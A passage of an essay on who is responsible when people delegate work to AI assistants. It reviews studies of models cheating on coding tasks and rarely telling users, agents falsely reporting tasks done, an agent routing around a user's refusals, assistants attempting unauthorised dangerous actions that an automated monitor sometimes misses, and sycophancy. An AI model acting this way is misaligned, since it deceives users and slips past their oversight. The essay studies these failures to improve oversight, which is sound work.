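If the leader has a grudge and tells a human secretary to keep inventing excuses, the secretary might well refuse, as many of the human agents did at some cost to themselves. If her assistant complies with everything, only the leader is left to object. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding ethical reminders to the instructions. General remarks about fairness and integrity were not enough to make the newer models they tested usually respond honestly. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when placed at the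 end of the user's own message, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put one there.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. This doesn't affect the dial results, because the program behind the dial wasn't a language model. The nearest recent evidence on how the models themselves behave comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), in which five models attempted coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

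These tasks test what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, not whether it obeys a user who wants it to lie, so they don't show whether the 93% still holds. They do suggest that much now depends on which assistant the user picks. That choice can itself be dishonest. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people who could choose an agent by its record of past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

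In the coding tasks, unlike the dice experiments, a model can also cheat without its user knowing. The three models that cheated gave the user a clear explanation of the conflict in only 27% of the cases where they did so. A model can truthfully report that all the tests pass without mentioning that it cheated, which the user may not have asked it to do.

### Felt, judged and actual responsibility

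Suppose that after some months the refusals no longer bother the leader, and she feels less responsible for them. Her colleagues, who know that software handles her mail, may also judge her less responsible. Whether she *is* less responsible depends instead on what she could control, what she could have known and what she owed her students. Questionnaires can measure feelings and judgments but not actual responsibility. In an experiment, however, the researcher decides what each participant can know and do, which is often enough to work out how responsible that person is.

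The dice experiments mainly measured behaviour, but they also collected guilt ratings. These were low even among the people who saw Engelmann and colleagues' table and turned the dial all the way to profit. Those people knew roughly what the program would report and could easily have chosen otherwise, so they were about as responsible for the false reports as if they had typed them in.

*Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their results, as something the mind constructs from cues such as timing and expectation. People can feel in control when they aren't, or not feel in control of something they largely caused.

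### A drone with one button

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how responsible people feel when they oversee a machine. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until it got into trouble, for example in bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine flights, it never greyed out the right action. Faas and colleagues arranged the tenth flight so that every action ended in a crash, then asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

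People with two, four or six options felt about equally responsible. Those with one option felt less responsible, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. In the earlier flights, the one-option group had also made the best decisions and made them faster. Cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy.

So the drone was safest with the people who felt least responsible for it. This is a problem for anyone who puts a human in charge of a machine hoping for both safety and responsibility. An accurate AI can keep the drone safe by removing every action but the right one, but people seem to need a choice between actions to feel responsible, even if they sometimes choose badly. An overseer may therefore feel fully responsible and still crash the drone, and a change that improves a system's safety record can leave its overseer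 feeling little responsibility for the results.

The AI in this experiment was always right until the last flight, which makes the single option look better than it is. If the AI sometimes removed the only safe action, an overseer with one button could do little about it. The participants were also novices, and no real drone crashed.

The study measured how responsible people felt, and the last flight allows a comparison with the facts because nobody could have saved that drone. People with six options still felt responsible for the crash, while people with one option felt less responsible, which was more accurate. The difference between the groups was partly justified, however, since a person with one option does have less control over most flights than a person with six.

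Faas and colleagues warn that designers might respond by offering "pseudo-choices". A company could add a second button that can't help, so that its overseers keep feeling responsible without having control. They would then make convenient scapegoats. The option to reject every action already seems to have been a pseudo-choice. Participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

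A user who can only allow or refuse what her assistant proposes is in a similar position to the overseer with one button, even before too many prompts wear down her attention. But her refusal may be more useful. If the leader refuses to let her assistant turn a student away, she can still answer the student's request herself, whereas the drone would have crashed if the overseer had refused.

It also isn't clear how much feeling responsible affects what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

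### A feeling and a second thought

When people turn on a lamp, they usually sense that they did it without having to think about it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, investigated whether people still have this sense when a computer acts on their instruction. They measured it indirectly. When someone deliberately causes something, the action and its result seem closer together in time than they are, so researchers take an underestimate of the interval as a sign that the participant feels they caused the result.

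In the first of two experiments, 36 participants pressed a key that set off a beep. The beep set off a spoken command from the computer, and the command moved a square on the screen. Participants underestimated the interval between the key press and the beep but overestimated the interval between the command and the movement. Their sense of having caused the events seemed to weaken along the chain.

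In the second experiment, 50 participants played a game in which they won or lost points depending on which way a ghost moved. In some rounds the participant pressed the left or right arrow, and the computer said "left" or "right" and moved the ghost that way. In other rounds the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants underestimated the interval before the computer spoke by about 42 milliseconds, but they did not underestimate the interval before the ghost moved, whichever key they had pressed. When asked afterwards who had caused the movement, they mostly credited themselves if they had picked the direction and mostly didn't if they had pressed the space bar.

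The two measures of felt responsibility, or something close to it, gave different results. Participants had no immediate sense of moving the ghost, but on reflection they correctly judged whether they had decided where it went. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should get them to reflect instead of relying on users' intuition.

That seems sensible, but the evidence is modest. The samples were small, estimates of fractions of a second measure what people feel only indirectly, and the task of moving a ghost harmed nobody. Participants who could pick the direction almost always picked the one that won points, so the experiment tested whether people will claim a success, not whether they will admit a failure.

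"Decline politely" is a bit like pressing an arrow key, and "handle my mail" is a bit like pressing the space bar. If the experiment carries over, neither instruction will give the leader much immediate sense of having refused the student. When she thinks about it later, she will recognise the refusal as hers if she said "decline politely", but if she said "handle my mail" she may still conclude that it had nothing to do with her. She would be less justified than the participants were, because the space bar left the direction to chance, whereas an instruction to handle a full inbox makes it quite likely that somebody gets turned away.

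### Handing over a hard choice

People may also delegate because they want to feel less responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people across two experiments a choice between two charities. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers paid out some of the donations. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. In the first experiment, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 7% of those offered a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

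In surveys, people tend to say that they don't want AI to make moral decisions, but they seem to mind less when the decision would otherwise fall to them. People also delegate decisions in economic games. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants gave a language model at least a fifth of their decisions in every situation, which also saved them from having to write a justification.

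In the second experiment, Hüholt and Szech asked participants how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and how much moral obligation they felt. On a five-point scale combining the answers, people who had delegated scored about three quarters of a point lower than people who had decided for themselves. Delegating to an AI was associated with a further drop of about a quarter of a point. The scale again measures felt responsibility, and the results are only correlations, since people who never felt very responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

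Other results do suggest a motive. Participants were more willing to delegate to an AI when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (30% against 26%), although a real decision weighs on people more. They were less willing to delegate to a person when the donation was real (16% against 21%). People offered an AI also rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think these participants convinced themselves that the AI was capable so that they could hand over the decision with a clear conscience. The shift was small, from 2.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale, but the reasons people gave in the first experiment fit the idea. Of those who delegated to an AI, 44% explained that it would decide better, and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second.

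If this is right, the leader may never notice that she is avoiding her students. Instead, she will come to believe that the assistant is better at scheduling than she is, which may be true.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's partner was an AI system than when it was another person. In four studies with about 300 to 600 participants each, people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nobody knew whose fault it was. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. When they imagined being the employee, they took on more of it with an AI partner than with a human one, by 7 points in the first study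 and about 10 in two others. When they judged someone else, the difference was 9 to 14 points. The best-supported explanation was that people saw the AI as less autonomous, and so less able to carry blame.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Hüholt and Szech compared people who gave a decision away with people who kept it, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who shared a decision with a machine with people who shared one with a colleague. An AI can make a person feel less responsible, but still reduce that feeling less than a colleague would. Hüholt and Szech also found an effect in the same direction. Among participants who kept the decision, those who could have given it to an AI felt slightly more responsible than those who could have given it to a person.

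Nyilasy and colleagues' participants also only imagined the mistake. Accepting blame for a loan they never processed had no consequences for them, and people might accept less blame when facing a real auditor.

### How others judge the user

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked people to judge a user whose AI system had hacked into bank accounts. In one version, the user told the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and the system chose to hack. For this comparison, about 160 people rated how much each party was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

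Observers rated the user who ordered the hacking at 87 for blame and the AI at 47. When the user had set only the goal, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. When the AI chose the goal as well, the user's rating stayed at about 49. So the user's blame depended mostly on whether the user had specified the means. This may be why using AI didn't reduce the blame for Robin, who had seen the blog post before publishing it.

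Together with the dice experiments, this means users have an incentive to be vague. Vague instructions make it easier to ask for something dishonest and reduce the blame if the dishonesty comes to light. However, the user's goal in Carro and Lagnado's story was innocent, and people might be harsher if they suspected that a user had been vague on purpose.

Part of the drop in blame is surely deserved, since a user who asks an AI for money has less control over a resulting bank robbery, and less reason to expect it, than one who orders the robbery. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) found a similar drop among 300 people who read about a legal decision made with varying amounts of help from AI. As the AI's involvement grew, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7, and ratings of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the scenarios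 also gave the human less authority as the AI did more, so participants may just have been responding to that difference.

In other cases people changed their judgments for no good reason. When Carro and Lagnado's story included the company that had developed the AI, participants thought the user had done less to cause the harm, though their view of the AI hardly changed. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had set only the goal fell from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same instruction as before.

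Kiener would call this a mistake. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the parties, but they seem to have done so anyway. The leader could take advantage of this by telling her student that the model had misread his message and the scheduling tool had then sent the refusal. He would probably blame her less than if she had said "my assistant turned you down", but she would owe him the same answer either way.

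## Asking users to state their reasons

A leader who blames her scheduling assistant may get away with it because nobody knows what she wanted from it. She may have only turned up a setting called "protect my time" without deciding what the time was for. A designer could make the assistant prompt her to write down what she wants to protect and why.

Her reasons would guide the assistant in cases her instructions don't cover. Suppose she writes "no meetings before 15 March", and on the 10th the funder's office asks for a call about an error in her budget. Going by the rule alone, the assistant should decline. If she has added "because my grant application is due that day", it can infer that she would want this call. The reason would also commit her, since she could hardly keep turning students away in April because of an application she submitted in March. And it would give the student something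 to question that a setting alone doesn't, since he could ask whether half an hour on his chapter really puts the application at risk.

### The parts of an agenda

Baum and colleagues turn this idea into a method with their normative agenda. This is a partial statement of what the leader cares about, since nobody could write down everything they care about. She can check and revise it, and it has four kinds of content.

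These are purposes, limits of authority, considerations and points of referral. The purposes include which aim comes first when two conflict. The limits cover actions, tools, data and people. The considerations apply when no rule settles a case. The points of referral are the situations in which the assistant must refer a decision back to the user, such as when it is unsure, when a lot is at stake, or when its decisions over many messages begin to drift in one direction.

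Much of this follows from her roles before she writes anything. Her university, for example, already expects her to keep unpublished work confidential. But her roles sometimes conflict. A student may need her urgently on the day a funder expects a report, and she has to decide what the assistant should do then.

The considerations are more a list of things to think about than a set of rules. The leader may ignore uninvited journalists, but not if one of them is an old collaborator who is writing an article, and no set of rules could list every such fact in advance. Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher John Horty in treating reasons as defaults, which hold until something defeats them. They also take from Jonathan Dancy the view that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

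A short agenda for the leader's assistant might look like this. The right-hand column shows what she adds after reading the first week's log.

| Part | First version | Added after the first inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep my mornings free for the grant application until 15 March. | Every thesis student who asks gets half an hour within seven days, even if it costs me a morning. |
| Limits of authority | You may accept, move or decline meetings of up to an hour. You may not promise money or send unpublished work outside the group. | You may not simply decline a thesis student. Offer another time. |
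| Considerations | Two people's contracts depend on the application. Collaborators abroad have few hours that overlap with mine. | Students often write late because they are stuck, so short notice doesn't make a request minor. |
| Points of referral | Ask me about anything that mentions illness, a complaint or a legal matter. | Tell me if more than a third of a week's refusals go to one group of people. |

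The log covers the week when nine of the twelve refusals went to students. None of the refusals broke the first version. Reading them together, the leader realises she had always meant her students to get a meeting but had never written it down. She also finds a conflict she hadn't settled. A student and a collaborator in Melbourne both wanted the only free hour on Tuesday, and the assistant chose the collaborator, who was harder to fit in. She agrees with the choice, provided the student gets another time soon. Then a student tells her he took "unavailable this month" to mean he should stop asking.

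Baum and colleagues want inspections to bring out commitments the user holds but hasn't stated, conflicts she left open, and objections from the people her assistant deals with. The new line about short notice also illustrates Dancy's view, since short notice may be a reason to turn down a journalist but is often a reason to say yes to a student.

### Specifying, running and inspecting

This approach draws partly on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery. A supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, steps in when necessary and learns from the result. The more the machine does, the harder it is to monitor, partly because the supervisor's attention drifts. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervisors must do most of their useful work before and after the machine acts.

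The leader therefore writes her agenda, lets the assistant run, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She might test a draft on invented messages before switching the assistant on. Some inspections are quick, such as a look at the day's refusals. Others cover several months or follow a change in her job, such as taking over a colleague's students. Baum and colleagues call the process a spiral because each round should refine her agenda.

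They make three demands on any system that runs on an agenda. The first, which they call articulability, is that she can express reasons as reasons. A system fails this if it reduces what she writes to fixed rules or a hidden score. If "students matter, especially when they are stuck" becomes a weight of 0.7, she can't tell what would outweigh it. The second, inspectability, is that she can compare what the assistant did with her agenda, both in single cases and over many. The record also has to be short enough to read, so a million correct justifications in machine-readable form would not do. The third, modifiability, is that she can change a single consideration without anyone retraining the model, and that the change reliably takes effect before her next inspection.

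An assistant may store a new line in its instructions without following it, so the fact that anyone can add one doesn't guarantee modifiability. The leader can test this by sending several invented requests from students who write at short notice, then removing the line about short notice and resending the same requests. If the answers don't change, the line has no effect on them.

There is reason to doubt current systems. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study that identified eleven kinds of failure among agents in live use. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't, so the leader should check her calendar and sent mail as well as the assistant's summary. They also cite 2025 research in which language models handled tidy moral examples well but struggled to pick out the relevant facts from a mass of detail. Such a model might miss a student's mention, in the fourth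 paragraph of a long email, that his funding ends in May.

Baum and colleagues think today's systems probably don't meet the three demands in full, and people should put off high-risk uses until they do. Waiting would be excessive for ordinary mail. The leader could let the assistant handle mail from journalists and keep student requests for herself until the assistant passes her tests.

### Expecting to explain a decision

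Even if the assistant follows her reasons, writing them down may not make them better. Baum and colleagues leave open how people will write agendas in practice, and how much they can inspect before their attention fails. But older research examines how people decide when they expect to justify themselves to others, an expectation psychologists call accountability. Aleksovska (2019) found 266 experiments on it up to 2016. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the field and asked when accountability reduces biases in judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes the biases worse.

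Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify them to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Some wrote down their thoughts on each policy before they took a position, and the rest afterwards.

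The researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. One who was torn between disgust at the crime and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
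| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People considered the most sides when they hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know what their listener believed. Among those who had already taken a position, people who expected to justify it wrote simpler thoughts than people who expected no audience. Participants who thought before taking a position but knew their listener's politics tended to shift towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale on which higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 4.8 with no audience, 5.5 with a liberal and 4.4 with a conservative. The benefit was modest, as even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 for complexity.

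It therefore matters when an assistant asks for reasons. If it asks during setup, the leader can still change her mind, but if it asks her to explain a refusal that has already gone out, she will probably look for ways to defend it. It also matters who will read her answer. If she is writing for a dean who wants more grant income, she will tend to favour grants. *Do the Right Thing* similarly describes how having to justify themselves can push managers towards the style of decision their own department respects, such as relying on figures in an advertising agency's research department or on empathy in its creative department.

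Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has views they don't know. An assistant may not be that kind of audience, because the leader doesn't expect it to be hurt or unconvinced. Typing her reasons into a box may therefore change little unless she expects a person to read them. Showing her students the part of the agenda that concerns them might do more than making her write a longer one.

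*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes answering for how one decides from answering for the outcome. In experiments, people who had to answer for how they decided searched more thoroughly for information and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. With an agenda, the leader mostly answers for how they decide. However, the experimenters usually didn't tell participants which procedures they would approve of. People in organisations tend to know which procedures are approved, so they can follow them without much thought.

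The wording of the request may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". By their reasoning, an assistant that asks "What should I know about your students?" might get a more honest answer than one that demands a justification. They acknowledge, however, that researchers have not fully studied such effects.

### Checking a machine's work

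The leader also has to read the log, and people who work with a mostly reliable machine tend to check it too little. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and their other instruments never did.

On six occasions the aid failed to mention something that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it about four times. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Similarly, a leader with a good assistant might make fewer mistakes in total but miss the ones her assistant makes.

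People can make fewer of these errors when they expect to answer for their work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants made fewer when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

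Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots accountable in simulated flights, this had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps pilots already answer for so much that an experimenter can't add to it. The pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this correlation may only mean that careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. If the feeling does matter, a clause in the terms of service will probably do less to make the leader feel accountable than knowing that she will see her students on Monday.

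### Reasons made up afterwards

Vallor and Vierkant discussed the habit of inventing reasons. Mosier and colleagues saw it in the pilots they studied, who sometimes "remembered" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. If the leader can't reliably say why she turned someone away last week, her written reasons may not be worth much.

But when the leader writes in her agenda that students come before journalists, she is committing to putting students first, not reporting what caused a past decision. That commitment can bind her even if she is wrong about her own motives. Other people can also compare what she wrote with what she does. If she cancels every student meeting the assistant books, they can tell her that she isn't acting on her stated reasons.

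This reply works better for the first version of an agenda than for revisions. By Friday she has been refusing requests for a week, and Tetlock and colleagues found that people who have already committed themselves mostly look for reasons they were right. She might add "research comes first in spring" because it makes the refusals look deliberate. If the system keeps dated versions, the student can at least see that she wrote the reason after she turned him away. Baum and colleagues also want the people an assistant deals with to contribute to inspections, and a student still waiting for a meeting will quite likely notice a convenient new reason.

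### Time and privacy

An agenda also takes work. Baum and colleagues warn that if users have to do all of it without support, the arrangement will fail even when the software is sound. If the leader spends an hour writing her agenda and twenty minutes a week inspecting the log, that comes to about eighteen hours in a year. This is far less than she would spend on the mail itself, and it seems a reasonable amount of time when her assistant can turn away people who depend on her.

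Designers could ask users for their reasons only when a task affects other people or is hard to undo. It would be unreasonable to ask someone to justify buying a train ticket. Tomašev and colleagues similarly call for stricter controls on sending an external email than on drafting one.

Reasons can also be private. Suppose the leader refuses all meetings after three o'clock because she is having treatment for cancer. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which need a lot of background also expose more sensitive information. She could write only "never after three, for personal reasons", but then the assistant can't work out which exceptions she would accept, so it has to ask her about each one. Or she could give the full reason and forbid the assistant to repeat it, which is safe only if nobody who writes to the assistant can trick it into revealing the reason. Most people would probably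 do better with the vaguer line. She owes the student an answer, but "I had a medical appointment" is enough.

### Agendas as a ritual

A user can write a careful agenda, open her assistant's log every Friday and file a record of the inspection, yet have no control over the assistant, which goes on turning students away. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". Organisations have the same problem with their own procedures. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, report the worry that when intelligence analysts have to answer for their methods, the methods may become "bureaucratic rituals" and the analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous.

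Baum and colleagues reply that their three demands make the pretence easier to detect, but don't claim that the demands prevent it. An agenda of stock phrases contains no reasons to weigh, and an inspection that never looks at patterns is inadequate. They add that the leader remains answerable whether or not she has done the paperwork, so complete inspection records don't excuse her from explaining to a student why he has waited six weeks.

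This helps once someone has complained. To find problems earlier, the leader could also check results, as Tetlock and Mellers suggest organisations should. She might count how many students who asked for a meeting got one within a week, whatever her agenda contains. But people can manipulate results too. When managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next, they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. An assistant that had to give every student a meeting within a week could book each of them for only five minutes. Reading some of the log and counting the meetings would catch more than doing either alone.

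### Reasons drafted by the assistant

An assistant could save the leader most of this work by drafting the agenda itself. Using her old mail, it might propose the line "Prioritise strategic funding opportunities over routine supervision." If she accepts it with a click, she has only the assistant's words to give the student when he asks for her reasons.

Users can state their reasons in borrowed words, as people often do with wording from lawyers and professional codes. If the leader tells the assistant that students come first unless something is due that day, and it turns this into a tidy sentence, the reason is still hers. But if the assistant also supplies the reason, working from her old mail, it can turn a bad habit into a principle. A leader who neglected her students last year would get an agenda under which the assistant neglects them this year, along with a justification for doing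 so.

A draft may also discourage her from thinking. The participants who considered the most sides did so before they had a position to defend, but a finished draft gives her a position at the start, and probably a flattering one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI systems may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to please whoever makes it. An assistant with that tendency is unlikely to write "You avoid students who are struggling."

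An assistant could help better by asking for her own words first and then pointing out what they leave unexplained. It could also show her two requests for the same hour and ask which she would accept, and why, or write the strongest objection a student might make and let her answer it. All of these take longer than accepting a draft, and some users will skip them.

A user can accept a draft and still make it her own later. The leader might read the line about funding, think of the two people whose contracts depend on her application, and decide that she agrees with the line for this month only. She could explain it to the student in different words and tell him when it will stop applying. If she can only read it out to him, she probably hasn't made it her own.

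## When an approval makes a user answerable

A user can accept a drafted agenda or allow a single step with one click. Suppose the leader's assistant shows her "Send 12 replies?" with the buttons "Allow" and "Refuse". She clicks "Allow" between two phone calls, and one of the replies turns the student away. The log now lists that rejection as one she approved.

She owed the student an answer even before she clicked, because she had set up the assistant and left it running. Without the click, he can ask why she had an assistant that turned him away. If she really approved the refusal, he can ask why *she* turned him away, and she can no longer reply that she never saw his message.

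A provider remains answerable for its part in an action after a user approves it, though people often talk as if the approval transferred responsibility to the user. An approval can transfer liability, for example when a contract makes whoever approves a payment bear the loss. But when one person comes to owe an answer, nobody else stops owing theirs. If the assistant should have shown the leader the student's message in full, the provider's engineers have as much to explain after her click as before it. At most, the click confirms that the refusal was her decision too.

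### Conditions for a valid approval

A user makes a step her own by approving it only if she understands it, can refuse it, has time to think about it, and has a workable alternative. If any of these conditions is missing, she may still have to explain why she clicked, but it is doubtful that she decided on the step.

The leader needs to know that one of the twelve replies refuses a thesis student, which "Send 12 replies?" doesn't mention. She doesn't need to understand the software. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing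 and the agent did another, so the approval covered only what the interviewee expected, not what the agent did.

A "Refuse" button doesn't guarantee that the leader can refuse. Another time, the same interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If the leader refuses to let her assistant turn the student away, the assistant might offer him ten minutes in June instead, which complies with her refusal but probably isn't what she wanted.

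A leader who gets sixty prompts an hour and gives each one thirty seconds will spend half of every hour on prompts. Sometimes the pressure comes from a deadline instead. One of the practitioners, with three hours left to deliver some work, said they would read nothing, let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it.

The alternative also has to be one she could reasonably choose. If eleven of the replies are urgent and she must send all twelve or none, her approval reveals very little about what she wanted for the student. She would have a workable alternative if she could hold back one reply and write it herself.

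### Consent to an operation

Informed consent in medicine has similar conditions. A surgeon has to explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient has to understand this and agree freely. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish a patient who really authorises an operation from one who has only satisfied the hospital's rules, perhaps by signing a form she couldn't understand. Clicking "Allow" always satisfies the software's rules, but the user may not have really authorised the action.

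The comparison has limits, because a patient consents to something that will happen to her own body. She can decline to hear the details because she is the one taking the risk. The leader's approval affects the student, and she can't waive the details on his behalf. So the leader arguably needs to know more before approving a refusal than a patient does before agreeing to an operation.

Consent also has a scope. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out hasn't agreed to lose a kidney, even if the surgeon thinks it would do her good. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers. Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which the assistant had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that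 Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user might have asked for a tidier set of changes without saying that the assistant could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence". Anyone who reads the leader's log and concludes that she wanted the student turned away may be making the same mistake.

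### A lawyer's signature

A lawyer who signs a court filing has a duty to check it, whereas a patient has no duty to check the surgeon's work. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer's signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. She can't excuse a false statement by saying she never read the filing.

Courts now apply this rule to citations invented by AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas did so in February 2026 in a patent case, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*. A lawyer with thirty years' experience had used ChatGPT to find precedents and hadn't checked them. His brief cited a case that doesn't exist and quoted sentences that no court had written. Five lawyers signed it. The other four didn't know that he had used AI, and two of them hadn't read the brief at all. The judge found that all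 five had broken the rule because a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check, and she wrote that the two who hadn't read the brief "did not have to sign the documents."

She fined the drafter $5,000, the two who hadn't read the brief $3,000 each, and a local lawyer who had read it without checking the citations $1,000. The fifth was a junior lawyer whose superiors had told him to make only minor edits to the work of a much more senior man. She thought this had put him in an "untenable position", and she admonished him publicly but didn't fine him.

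The drafter had asked the judge to hold him alone responsible, but she also fined three of the others and gave him the largest fine. Several people can be fully answerable for the same brief, and the junior lawyer's treatment suggests that they don't necessarily deserve the same penalty.

Lack of time didn't release anyone from the duty. Two of the drafter's close relatives were dying when he wrote the brief. The judge was sympathetic but pointed out that he could have asked for an extension or asked colleagues for help. The local lawyer had received the drafts on the day they were due, and the judge still found that he had broken the rule. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Law360 article, describes a similar case before a federal magistrate judge in Delaware. Three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but the judge fined only two. The third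 had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

A sensible duty to check before approving would depend on how much other people have at stake. One could argue that the leader's click should work like a lawyer's signature on a filing, since the email goes out in her name, the student relies on it, and nobody makes her click "Allow". But a lawyer signs relatively few filings, has days or weeks to prepare each one, and knows how to look up a case. Nobody could meet the same standard for sixty prompts an hour. Turning down a thesis student is closer to signing a brief than to accepting a calendar invitation, so the leader should read that reply before she sends it, even if she approves a dozen others unread.

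### What people catch

Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code that bear on how well users check what they approve. The assistant used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented. Some difference is unsurprising, because plans come up less often and a programmer may reject a decent plan to get a better one.

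A better test is to give people something they ought to refuse. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Adding human review to the automated check would have caught only 6 more, and 110 would still have got past both.

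About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered fifty or more prompts. This is the best available measure of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a user answers many prompts. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

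There are other reasons for caution. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and they had nothing to lose if it broke. They also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product, and an automated check should be good at catching a blatantly dangerous command. So 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how often programmers catch a bad command in their own projects. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the automated check would probably still catch more.

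People did much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. There were few prompts, each described the action in plain words, and more than a third deserved a refusal. A programmer may answer hundreds of harmless prompts before meeting a bad one, which seems much harder.

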